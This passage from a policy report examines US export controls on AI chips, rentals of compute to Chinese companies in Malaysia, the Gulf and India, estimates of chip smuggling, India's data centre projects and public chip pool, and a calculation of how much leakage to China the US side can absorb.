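The last column leaves out the exemption for recommender systems. It also shows how the rule affects countries outside the list of five. Local companies in India can still buy chips without a licence, and BIS has formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused limit on Indian imports. But an operator in Mumbai that wants chips for a large Chinese tenant now needs permission.

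The rule makes more difference in the UAE, where G42 has been able to import chips without a licence since July. The new BIS control covers data centres "wherever located" and appears to apply even to companies that need no licence for ordinary imports. If so, Washington has regained a say over large Chinese tenants at Core42, though not over the cybersecurity of G42's sites or the number of chips G42 buys. In Saudi Arabia and Qatar, every buyer already needed a licence, so the main gain there is that the terms on Chinese tenants are now partly public.

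The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse export status. That gives India and the Gulf states a reason to watch their own operators. It also makes moving to a neighbouring country less attractive to operators. The Philippines, for example, isn't on the list, so the chips that Aolani plans to install there need no licence unless they are for a large Chinese tenant. But the secretary could add the country at short notice.

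### Chips that are already installed

The rule is weaker for existing data centres, because BIS normally requires a licence when chips are shipped, and a rental contract signed in 2025 may involve no new shipment. BIS therefore treats it as a transfer that needs a licence if an operator starts providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. An operator that was already doing so before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

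That deadline falls on 17 February 2027. An operator that ignores it could keep its chips running but might never receive another American one. The threat is serious for a growing company such as Aolani, but less so for an operator with no plans to expand, since Blackwell chips remain useful for several years.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers also object that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Operators had relied on more than a decade of official advice that cloud services were not exports. If BIS now argues that they broke the law, some will probably contest the claim, and others may drop their Chinese tenants to avoid legal risk.

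In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote use directly, without depending on a shipment or a change of use. It could also apply to data centres inside the United States, whereas the November rule covers only overseas sites.

### Malaysia looks for its importers

Malaysia's government at first played down the affair. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry added that routine visits to data centres did not mean it had cleared anyone, according to Teoh.

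After the new rule appeared, Johari asked Washington to clarify the licences and the treatment of services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He promised to notify all 117 approved data centre projects, of which 55 were operating by November. On 24 November the ministry had the investment agency advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies.

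On 1 December Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said his officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Washington may not have a complete list either, since most Malaysian buyers needed no US licence before November. Nvidia and the companies that assemble its servers probably have the best records.

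Investors reacted before the rule came out. By 13 November, bankers had told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. This is the impression of a few executives, and it describes paused deals, not cancelled projects. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the first days of the scandal.

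The longer-term damage depends on how many projects need Chinese tenants. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but a property consultant in Johor said that investors had become more selective and had not left. American cloud companies may benefit, because they can bring chips to Johor without a licence while local competitors wait for one. They may also find cheaper land and power if Chinese demand falls. Malaysia could then end up with fewer data centres than it planned and a much larger American share of them.

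### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has the most at stake after Malaysia, because many of the companies that buy and rent out chips in the region have their offices there. It is investigating Megaspeed too, and its police questioned Alice Huang in 2025. On 12 November the authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the two sides were still talking and that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around US controls.

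An earlier fraud case shows why Singapore needs help from abroad. In 2025 its law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that servers probably containing Nvidia chips had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The investigators could follow the servers only to the border and had to ask Malaysia and the United States what happened to them after that.

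Thailand and Indonesia have smaller roles in the Megaspeed case, as home to two of its listed subsidiaries. But both now face the same licence requirement as Malaysia, and both host compute for Chinese companies. The New York Times found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres (34%) in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). That share is close to Garcia Herrero's figure of 32% of capacity with known Chinese links. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that build, supply or run such data centres, so the curbs will cost some of them money as well.

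### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a good count of the chips that smugglers take into China. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate covers every route, and CNAS did not know how many chips came through Southeast Asia.

A second clue is that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since January 2025 with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At the average of about $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, a billion dollars would buy around 30,000 chips, so "billions" suggests at least 60,000. These are allegations, however, and the chips may have taken different routes.

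| Evidence | Period and scope | Number of chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate | 2024, all routes into China | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 | Very wide range |
| US smuggling charges | Six cases since January 2025 | 60,000 or more, from their value | Unproven, and not limited to Southeast Asia |
| Megaspeed's imports that Nvidia did not see | One company, to late 2025 | Tens of thousands | Some may be in storage or at other sites |

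If 20,000 to 60,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China, in the same mix as its imports, they would add 35,000 to 105,000 H100e, or 2 to 7% of the roughly 1.5 million that China had at the start of 2026. Rentals in Southeast Asia seem to provide more, about 15% of Chinese companies' compute. But Megaspeed would not be the only source of smuggled chips, and the chips accumulate from year to year. CNAS's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 alone equals about 9% of China's stock if each chip matched an H100. Smuggling may therefore have supplied as much compute as the rentals, even though the largest rental deals are easier to find.

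### Stopping a smuggler and stopping a tenant

The two kinds of leak differ most in what Washington can do after it discovers them. Once a Blackwell chip is in Shanghai, neither Nvidia nor BIS can inspect it or get it back. US prosecutors can charge the people who moved it, and Nvidia can refuse to supply the company again, but the chip may keep working for years. Prevention has to come earlier, through checks on buyers, visits to data centres and perhaps the signal-timing method that BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. Visits help only if inspectors count the chips. Megaspeed had Nvidia's approval and the Commerce Department's attention, but tens of thousands of its chips were still hard to locate.

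An operator can end a rental the same day by locking the tenant out, and a cluster of 36,000 chips is too large and expensive to hide easily. Washington also needs to persuade only a few dozen operators, nearly all of which want more American chips. The main difficulty is identifying the real tenant when resellers or newly created companies stand in between. Even after the contract ends, the tenant keeps any model it has already trained.

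A successful crackdown on rentals could also make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented Blackwells in Johor can apply for H200s, use Huawei's chips, try to rent in a country with less scrutiny, or pay more for Blackwells on the black market. Developers that choose the black market would be replacing compute that an operator can switch off with chips in China that nobody outside the country can switch off.

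## India: American cloud investment and a public chip pool

Indian companies can generally still buy AI chips without a US licence, unlike their competitors in Malaysia. American companies have promised tens of billions of dollars for Indian data centres, and the government's IndiaAI Mission rents chips to local developers at subsidised prices. Most of the large data centres will not open before 2028.

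### Google at Visakhapatnam

The biggest project is Google's planned 1 GW AI hub at Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Google announced the $15 billion plan in October 2025, with the data centre developer AdaniConneX and the telecoms company Airtel as partners, and broke ground in April 2026. Six months later, excavators were still clearing forest and farmland, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Opponents put up posters warning that people "cannot drink data". Google says it will cool the site with air and that the hub will use about as much water as a large office.

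The state's chief minister has set the opening for 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That is the earliest date that fits Google's schedule. In August 2026 a Google manager said the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months, according to *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh 2026), a Japanese summary of an Indian newspaper interview. Google wants to finish all phases within about five years.

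A full gigawatt would provide about 1.3 million H100e at the same ratio of compute to power as the first Stargate UAE buildings. The $15 billion probably won't pay for the full site, even though Google's own chips may cost it less than Nvidia's. That sum would pay for about 400 MW at the estimated price of the Stargate buildings, and Google is also building undersea cables and power lines.

Google presents the hub partly as a service to India. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes plans to expand Indian-language tools. The new cables will link the site directly to Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe, so Google could also serve customers on several continents from there.

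### Reliance at Jamnagar

Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, is building two projects at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat. The first is a data centre for its own AI business, Reliance Intelligence. In June 2026 the company told shareholders that it expected to commission 120 MW by the end of the year, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). That would be enough to run about 52,000 Blackwell chips, or 130,000 H100e. According to Yadav's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026), the data centre is intended to serve consumers, businesses and farmers, with AI tools in 22 Indian languages.

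The second is a 168 MW data centre for Meta, due by mid-2028. Reliance will design, build, power and run it, and Meta will lease the capacity. According to a joint statement quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), the site "will serve Meta's global infrastructure". Reliance will run both sites, but only the first is mainly for Indian users.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Tata

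Microsoft and Amazon have announced large investments in India but have not published how much power capacity their AI data centers there will have. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion over four years. A day later Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030, but that covers all its businesses, including online retail. Amazon's earlier commitment of $12.7 billion by 2030 is a better guide to its AI investment because it was for cloud infrastructure. Both companies already run cloud regions in India.

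In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting with 100 MW and an option to grow to 1 GW. TCS would own and run the buildings, and OpenAI would use the compute. The announcement left open who would own the chips.

| Project | Size | Owner or operator | Main users | Stage | Date of information |
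|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | Google, with Indian partners | Google and its customers, in India and abroad | Early construction, first phase due in 2028 | December 2026 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 120 MW | Reliance | Indian consumers and companies | Due by the end of 2026 | June 2026 |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Reliance | Meta | Announced, due by mid-2028 | June 2026 |
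| TCS HyperVault | 100 MW, with an option for 1 GW | TCS | OpenAI | Announced | February 2026 |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Microsoft | Cloud customers | Older regions running, expansion announced | December 2025 |
| Amazon | $12.7 billion for cloud | Amazon | Cloud customers | Older regions running, expansion announced | December 2025 |
| IndiaAI pool | More than 38,000 chips | 14 or 15 suppliers | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Available to rent, with low use | November 2026 |

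The four projects with a power figure add up to about 1.4 GW, and American companies are the main users of more than 90% of it. If filled with Blackwells, the projects would hold about 600,000 chips. In November 2026 the venture investor Rajan Anandan said that India could have a million active AI chips within two years, according to Business Standard's *India's AI, startup boom still in early stages, says Peak XV's Anandan* (2026). That looks optimistic, because Google will have barely opened its first phase by then. Even if all four projects were full, Microsoft, Amazon and others would have to supply another 400,000 chips.

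### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 103.7 billion, or just over $1 billion. Its best-known part is a pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. The government subsidizes the use of most of these chips rather than buying them. It accepts the companies that bid the lowest hourly prices and pays part of the bill when an approved user rents a chip.

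The pool's reported size grew quickly. A member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, asked when the first 10,000 GPUs would be delivered (Rajya Sabha, 2025). By March 2026 the total was 38,231, at a subsidised price of about Rs 65 (roughly 70 US cents) per hour, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. The average winning bid in the first three rounds was nearly Rs 115, so users pay a little over half of that.

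Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms (part of Reliance), Tata Communications and Yotta, a data centre company, among the suppliers. The first round covered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. Some of the others, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, were much weaker. If the average chip in the pool is about as fast as an H100, the whole pool provides around 38,000 H100e, a quarter as much as Helios in Texas.

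Developers have used only a small part of the public chip pool. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million hours of GPU time by August 2026. The full pool could supply that in about ten days. The figure probably leaves out some of the largest allocations, because in 2025 the government promised Sarvam, a start-up that builds Indian-language models, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours. Adding Sarvam's share would bring the total to only 8% of what the pool could provide in a year.

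A senior official told Business Standard in October, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Two weeks later, the same newspaper reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports could be right, because a start-up may need newer chips than the public pool offers, or a large block of them in one place, and may not want to wait for a committee to approve its project.

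Spending has also been slow. By February 2026 the Mission's implementing agency had received Rs 4 billion, or 3.9% of the budget, according to the website veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary answer. A chip counts as "onboarded" when a supplier offers it through the programme, and the government spends little on it until someone rents it.

The government now plans to take on more of the risk. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it intends to buy five years of GPU time from the suppliers in advance and pass it on to users as they apply. At the earlier average price, that would cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half the Mission's budget.

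The Indian government is due to receive a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026). At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would be too small to give the government control of the company or its models.

### India under US export rules

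The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in the middle tier, with a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The public pool would have fitted within that limit, but Reliance's first 120 MW would have been more than double it. Under the separate 7% cap for American cloud companies, Google would have needed more than 18 million H100e worldwide to put 1.3 million at Visakhapatnam, which is more than all companies combined had in January 2026.

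The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry group, warned in January 2025 that the rule would do little harm at first but could delay or shrink data centres that needed hundreds of thousands of chips. India also had a diplomatic grievance, because the United States had called it a Major Defense Partner since 2016 yet placed it in a lower tier than Taiwan or South Korea and in the same one as Saudi Arabia.

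With that rule gone, an ordinary Indian buyer, unlike Humain or Qai, needs no US licence and makes no promises to the US government about security or matching investment.

Since November 2023, India has also required companies to get authorisation before importing laptops and servers. American exporters disliked the requirement, and it became part of the trade talks.

### What the trade and technology agreements say

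In February 2025 Donald Trump and Narendra Modi launched a technology initiative called TRUST. As part of it, they promised an industry roadmap for building, financing and powering large amounts of "U.S.-origin AI infrastructure" in India.

A year later the two governments agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal. According to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), they will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data centre equipment. India agreed to end restrictive import licensing for American information technology. Both sides also promised to cooperate on export controls and reviews of foreign investment. The statement does not specify a number of chips, guarantee India future supplies, or cover who may rent the chips after they arrive.

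Even these terms are not yet binding. In mid-November 2026 India's commerce secretary said the two countries could sign the deal only after the US had put a new tariff system in place, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026). On 3 December the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, blamed changes in US policy for the delay (Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress*, 2026). The delay does not stop chip imports, because they never depended on the deal.

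India also joined the Pax Silica initiative in February 2026. Membership makes it awkward for Washington to treat India as a suspect destination again, but it gives India no legal right to chips.

### A tax holiday until 2047

India's budget of February 2026 offers foreign cloud companies that use data centres in India a tax holiday until 2047 on income from customers around the world. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax. If the foreign company rents its data centre from a related Indian company, the tax authorities will accept a declared profit of 15% on the Indian company's costs.

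The terms encourage exports of compute. An American company that uses Indian servers for customers in Europe pays no Indian income tax on that business for two decades. India gets construction, jobs and some tax from the local landlord. The reseller rule also gives India a company to regulate, but that company might only sign contracts and send bills while engineers abroad control the servers.

### Is India the least likely to leak to China?

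India has stronger reasons than Malaysia or the Gulf states to keep Chinese companies out. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in June 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps that month. In April, it had begun to require government approval for investments from countries that share a land border with it, a rule that mainly affected China.

The TikTok ban matters most for data centres, because ByteDance can justify a cluster in Malaysia partly by its business in the region but has much less business to serve in India. The investment rule makes it hard for a Chinese company to build or buy a data centre in India the way GDS did in Johor. The rule doesn't stop anyone from renting chips over the internet, because a rental is not an investment. Relations between India and China have improved since late 2024, and Modi visited China in August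 2025.

India also has a long tradition of non-alignment, which its diplomats now call strategic autonomy. It buys Russian oil and weapons despite American pressure, so it may also resist pressure over chips. In February 2026 Washington dropped a 25% penalty tariff over the oil on condition that India stop buying it, according to DGA Group's *U.S. and India Announce Framework for Interim Trade Agreement* (2026).

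The best-documented re-export case also involves Russia. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, had sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Many had come to India from Malaysia. Each server holds eight chips, so the shipments contained nearly 9,000 chips, almost a quarter as many as the IndiaAI pool offers today. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya days after the report. India's foreign ministry responded that, to its understanding, the sanctioned Indian companies had not broken Indian law.

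The case shows that an unlikely company could move thousands of AI chips through India, though it is poor evidence that India sympathises with Beijing. The US government had no licence application to review before the chips reached India, and Indian law did not stop them from leaving, so smugglers could try the same route to China.

Rentals may become a second weak point. Because Indian demand is low, the government is likely to encourage the IndiaAI suppliers to sell compute at commercial prices "to anyone globally", as an official told Business Standard. Under the US rule of November 2026, a data centre can supply Chinese companies with up to about 760 H100s' worth of compute without a licence. If each of 14 suppliers did this from one separate site, Chinese tenants could legally rent more than 10,000 H100s, over a quarter of the pool. Nobody is known to be near that upper limit. The chips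 are also mostly H100s and H200s, and Washington already licenses H200s for sale to China.

The claim holds up for rentals, at least compared with Malaysia, where about half the capacity serves Chinese customers. The border dispute only partly explains this. Google, Meta and OpenAI are also the main users of most of the large new sites, and they have more to lose from breaching US rules than a small cloud company does. The claim is much weaker for smuggling. India has a known case of large-scale re-export, and ordinary buyers there face no American licence check, unlike those in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

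### The Indian debate about control

Indians who worry about American-owned data centres often point to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. In July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara, Microsoft cut off its email and other cloud services. Nayara had broken no Indian law and had paid for its licences. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

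Critics took this as proof that a foreign supplier can shut down an Indian company because of another government's decisions. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank in Delhi, called for "Digital Swaraj", or digital self-rule, including a cloud under Indian control. The location of the servers mattered little in the Nayara case, since Microsoft could block the accounts from anywhere. But the outcome gives the other side some support, because Microsoft has a large business in India and gave way quickly once the dispute reached an Indian court.

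Supporters of foreign investment argue that the sites bring skills and supply chains that India can build on. In December 2026 Google announced a plant at Visakhapatnam that will assemble complete AI racks, along with a logistics centre to store equipment, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). Nara Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's technology minister, called the partnership "a pivotal step" towards making the state a global AI hub. The plant would give India workers who can install and repair AI systems, but the chips still have to come from abroad.

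The same limit applies to projects that Indian companies describe as sovereign. Reliance owns and runs its Jamnagar site but uses foreign chips, and it also distributes Google's Gemini models to its phone customers. The IT ministry acknowledges the problem in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, which notes that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country". Indian ownership can protect India's use of the chips it already has, but no Indian company can replace them if the supply stops.

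### What India could direct in a crisis

Suppose that in 2030 the United States threatens India with sanctions over Russian oil. The Indian government fears cyberattacks on its power grid and wants 5,000 H100e for a month to run defensive AI models. Google has finished its full gigawatt at Visakhapatnam, and India's public chip pool is the same size as today.

Indian officials could shut down the 1.3 million H100e at Visakhapatnam within hours by cutting the power or sending police into the building, but they could count on directing almost none of that capacity. They could not make the chips do useful work on their own, because Google's engineers hold the passwords, many of those engineers work outside India, and the chips depend on Google's own software. If Indian ministries already rent capacity there, they can use it only as long as Google keeps their accounts open, and a US sanctions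 order could force Google to close them.

To use a chip in the public pool, the government would contact an Indian company such as Yotta. If the latest round goes ahead as planned, the state will have paid for five years' use of 10,000 GPUs, so it could assign half of them to the grid and ask the start-ups to wait. It would need the suppliers' cooperation to use the other chips, but most of the suppliers are Indian companies subject to Indian courts and ministries.

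| | Google's completed site | The public pool |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 1.3 million H100e | About 38,000 H100e |
| Who controls the accounts | Google | Mostly Indian suppliers |
| How much India could shut down | All | All |
| How much India could direct against Washington's wishes | Almost none | 10,000 chips by contract, and probably most of the rest |
| What Washington could do at once | Order Google to cut off users | Block new chips, repairs and software support |

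The pool's advantage would shrink over time, because chips break down and newer models need faster ones. Some of the pool may also run in American data centres, because the suppliers' offerings include Amazon and Google chips, which those companies mostly rent out instead of selling.

The full site at Visakhapatnam would still be more than 30 times the size of the public pool. Reliable control of 3% of the site would give India the equivalent of the entire pool. India could ask for that share in return for land, power and two decades of tax relief. For the control to be reliable, Indian engineers would have to hold the passwords and be able to run the chips without Google's help. The published terms of the tax holiday require only an Indian reseller.

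## Counting third-country compute for the US side, for China or for neither

Google's hub at Visakhapatnam will be in India, belong to an American company and serve customers on several continents, so an analyst could reasonably count it as Indian or as American. Most large sites in the Gulf and Malaysia raise the same problem.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts countries' positions across the whole AI supply chain in two ways, by company headquarters and by territory. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position by headquarters and four by territory. The report adds that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control. Counting compute by who uses it would be most useful for assessing the balance between the United States and China, but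 it is also the hardest count to make.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The legal column covers ordinary purchases. Since 19 November, supplying chips for a large Chinese tenant has generally needed a US licence in all five countries.

| Country | Running AI compute | Main operators | Main tenants | US legal condition | Evidence of leaks to China |
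|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 7,000 H100e at Microsoft; buildings for another 253,000 finished but not running | Microsoft, G42 | Microsoft's cloud customers; OpenAI expected | No licence for G42 (until April 2027) or eight US companies | Older allegations about G42; no known leak of AI compute |
| Saudi Arabia | One AMD system, size not public | Humain | Saudi and foreign customers; a US company and Nebius expected | Licence for every buyer | No known case |
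| Qatar | Qai was installing chips in October, number not public | Qai, MEEZA | Not public | Licence for every buyer; up to 300,000 chips promised through 2028, of which up to 100,000 are for Qai | No known case |
| Malaysia | No chip count; about 1,400 MW of data centres of all kinds | Aolani, YTL, US and Chinese cloud companies | Chinese companies (about half of capacity), US cloud companies | Licence for most local buyers | Large rentals; suspected smuggling |
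| India | Public pool of over 38,000 chips, little used; US cloud regions, size not public | Indian suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon | Start-ups, researchers, cloud customers | Generally no licence | Servers re-exported to Russia in 2024; suspected route to China |

The missing number for Malaysia matters most, because Malaysia probably has more AI chips than the other four and certainly has more Chinese tenants. Trade data allow a rough estimate. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025), which used Taiwanese figures. At the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, that would be about 190,000 chips, or 190,000 to 475,000 H100e depending on the model. Some of those chips may not have been installed, and others may have left the country.

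A second set of trade figures suggests that many chips did leave Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics rarely match, so the $3.2 billion gap isn't proof of smuggling, but it is enough to buy about 94,000 chips. Malaysian seizures have been tiny in comparison. In October 2026 the authorities reported intercepting $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, which is about 0.4% of the gap (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

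India is harder to classify than its politics suggest. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study by the research group C4ADS, lists India with Vietnam and Malaysia among the places through which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China.

The evidence from the Gulf is of ties to China, not leaks. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that an Emirati government platform, TAMM, relies on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Both governments are evidently willing to buy from China as well as the United States. But selling cloud services in Riyadh does not in itself give a Chinese company the use of American chips there.

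### How world AI compute divides

Epoch AI's import data count chips by location. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of production, so customs records show where they go next. By this method, 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

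Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, wherever they are. It starts from chip makers' sales and uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is close to the 72% by coincidence, since it includes chips the five companies own abroad and leaves out those owned by CoreWeave and other American firms. Because of those omitted firms, the full American-owned share must be higher than 71%.

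Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects compute by region, puts China's share at around 11% in the same ownership data, measured in gigawatts. China's share of the actual computing is probably a little lower, because its chips are less efficient and need more power for the same work.

The ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company, so Aolani's chips in Malaysia don't count as Chinese even if ByteDance rents all of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* confirms that the totals for China leave out compute rented abroad. They also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* comes closest to a count by user, but it covers only the largest AI developers, and its figures can't be added up into national totals.

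*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists large clusters by location in an older dataset, but notes that location does not necessarily determine who uses them. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound because much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

| Dataset | Counts by | United States | China | Period | Main gap |
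|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip imports | Location | 72% | About 10% | Added from 2022 to mid-2026 | Does not identify users |
| Epoch AI's chip owners | Owner | Over 71% | About 11%, in gigawatts | End of 2025 | No smuggled chips; rented chips count for the landlord |
| Epoch AI's chip users | User | No national total | No national total | Varies by company | Covers only the largest developers |
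| Cluster data | Location | Almost 75% | Lower bound only | May 2025 | Misses many sites, above all in China |

China's real share is therefore likely to be above 10%. Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the volumes that sellers handle inside China. The two results overlap substantially. The median estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, and would bring China's total to about 2 million H100e at the start of 2026, or 13% of a world total of 15 million.

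The smuggled amount could also be larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips. At the same compute per watt as Helios in Texas, that would be up to 1.8 million H100e, though older chips would provide much less. The SemiAnalysis figure is a year more recent than Epoch AI's.

Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. If IFP is right that compute abroad makes up 23% of what they use, their total would be about 2.6 million H100e, or 17% of the world's compute. This calculation combines estimates with different dates and methods, so the share could easily be several percentage points off. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't make a much better estimate until it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

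The rest of the world received about 18% of the compute by location, which would be 2.7 million H100e out of 15 million. That share includes Europe, Japan and other American allies, so the five countries in the first table hold only part of it. Their plans are much larger. Europe 2031 lists announced gigawatt-scale projects totalling almost 24 GW outside the United States, China and Europe, of which 13.5 GW are in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India. It projects that all the countries in this group will hold about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

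The absolute numbers go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 15 million in January. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world would have had roughly 36 million H100e by early December, and the first two Stargate UAE buildings would hold 0.7% of the total.

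### How much leakage the US side can absorb

A foreign data centre can help both sides, for example if OpenAI rents most of it and a Chinese company rents the rest. The following calculation, which is original to this report, gives the share of Chinese use at which such a site stops improving the American position.

Suppose that the US bloc has U units of compute and China has C. A third country adds K units that would not otherwise exist. Chinese users get a share c of these, called the leak share, and the host's own users get a share h. The US bloc gets the remaining 1 − c − h. The new ratio of American to Chinese compute is higher than the old one if:

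(U + (1 − c − h)K) / (C + cK) > U / C

Multiplying both sides by the denominators and cancelling the terms they share gives C(1 − c − h) > Uc. Solving for c then gives the limit:

c < (1 − h) × C / (U + C)

K drops out of the formula, so the limit is the same for a small site and a large one, although a large site moves the ratio further. Excluding the host's share, the ratio rises if China gets a smaller share of the site's compute than it has of the two sides' existing compute.

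With U = 70 and C = 12, China has 12 out of 82 units, so the limit is 14.6% if the host uses nothing. If the host uses 30%, the limit falls to 10.2%. More recent estimates change the result by a few points:

| Starting position | U | C | Limit on c if h = 0 | Limit on c if h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 70 | 12 | 14.6% | 10.2% |
| Location data, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72 | 10 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
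| With the median estimate of smuggled chips | 72 | 13 | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| With smuggled chips and rentals abroad | 72 | 17 | 19.1% | 13.4% |

The second row is the best documented and the strictest, so the examples below use its limit of 12.2%. The third and fourth rows assume that the location data leave out smuggled and rented chips.

The test becomes more lenient as China acquires more chips, because a thousand leaked chips are a smaller proportional gain for a country that already has two million than for one that has one million. A higher limit in the table is therefore not a reason for Washington to worry less about leaks, since it only means that China started with more chips.

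The absolute gap, U minus C, follows a different rule. It widens whenever the US bloc gets more of the new compute than China does:

1 − c − h > c, or c < (1 − h) / 2

If the host uses none of the site's compute, the site widens the gap as long as Chinese users have less than half of it. When their share is between 12.2% and 50%, the site therefore increases the American lead in chips but lowers the ratio of American to Chinese chips. Someone worried about China catching up will look at the ratio, while someone who cares about how many more AI systems the US side can run will look at the gap.

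### A Gulf site and a Johor site

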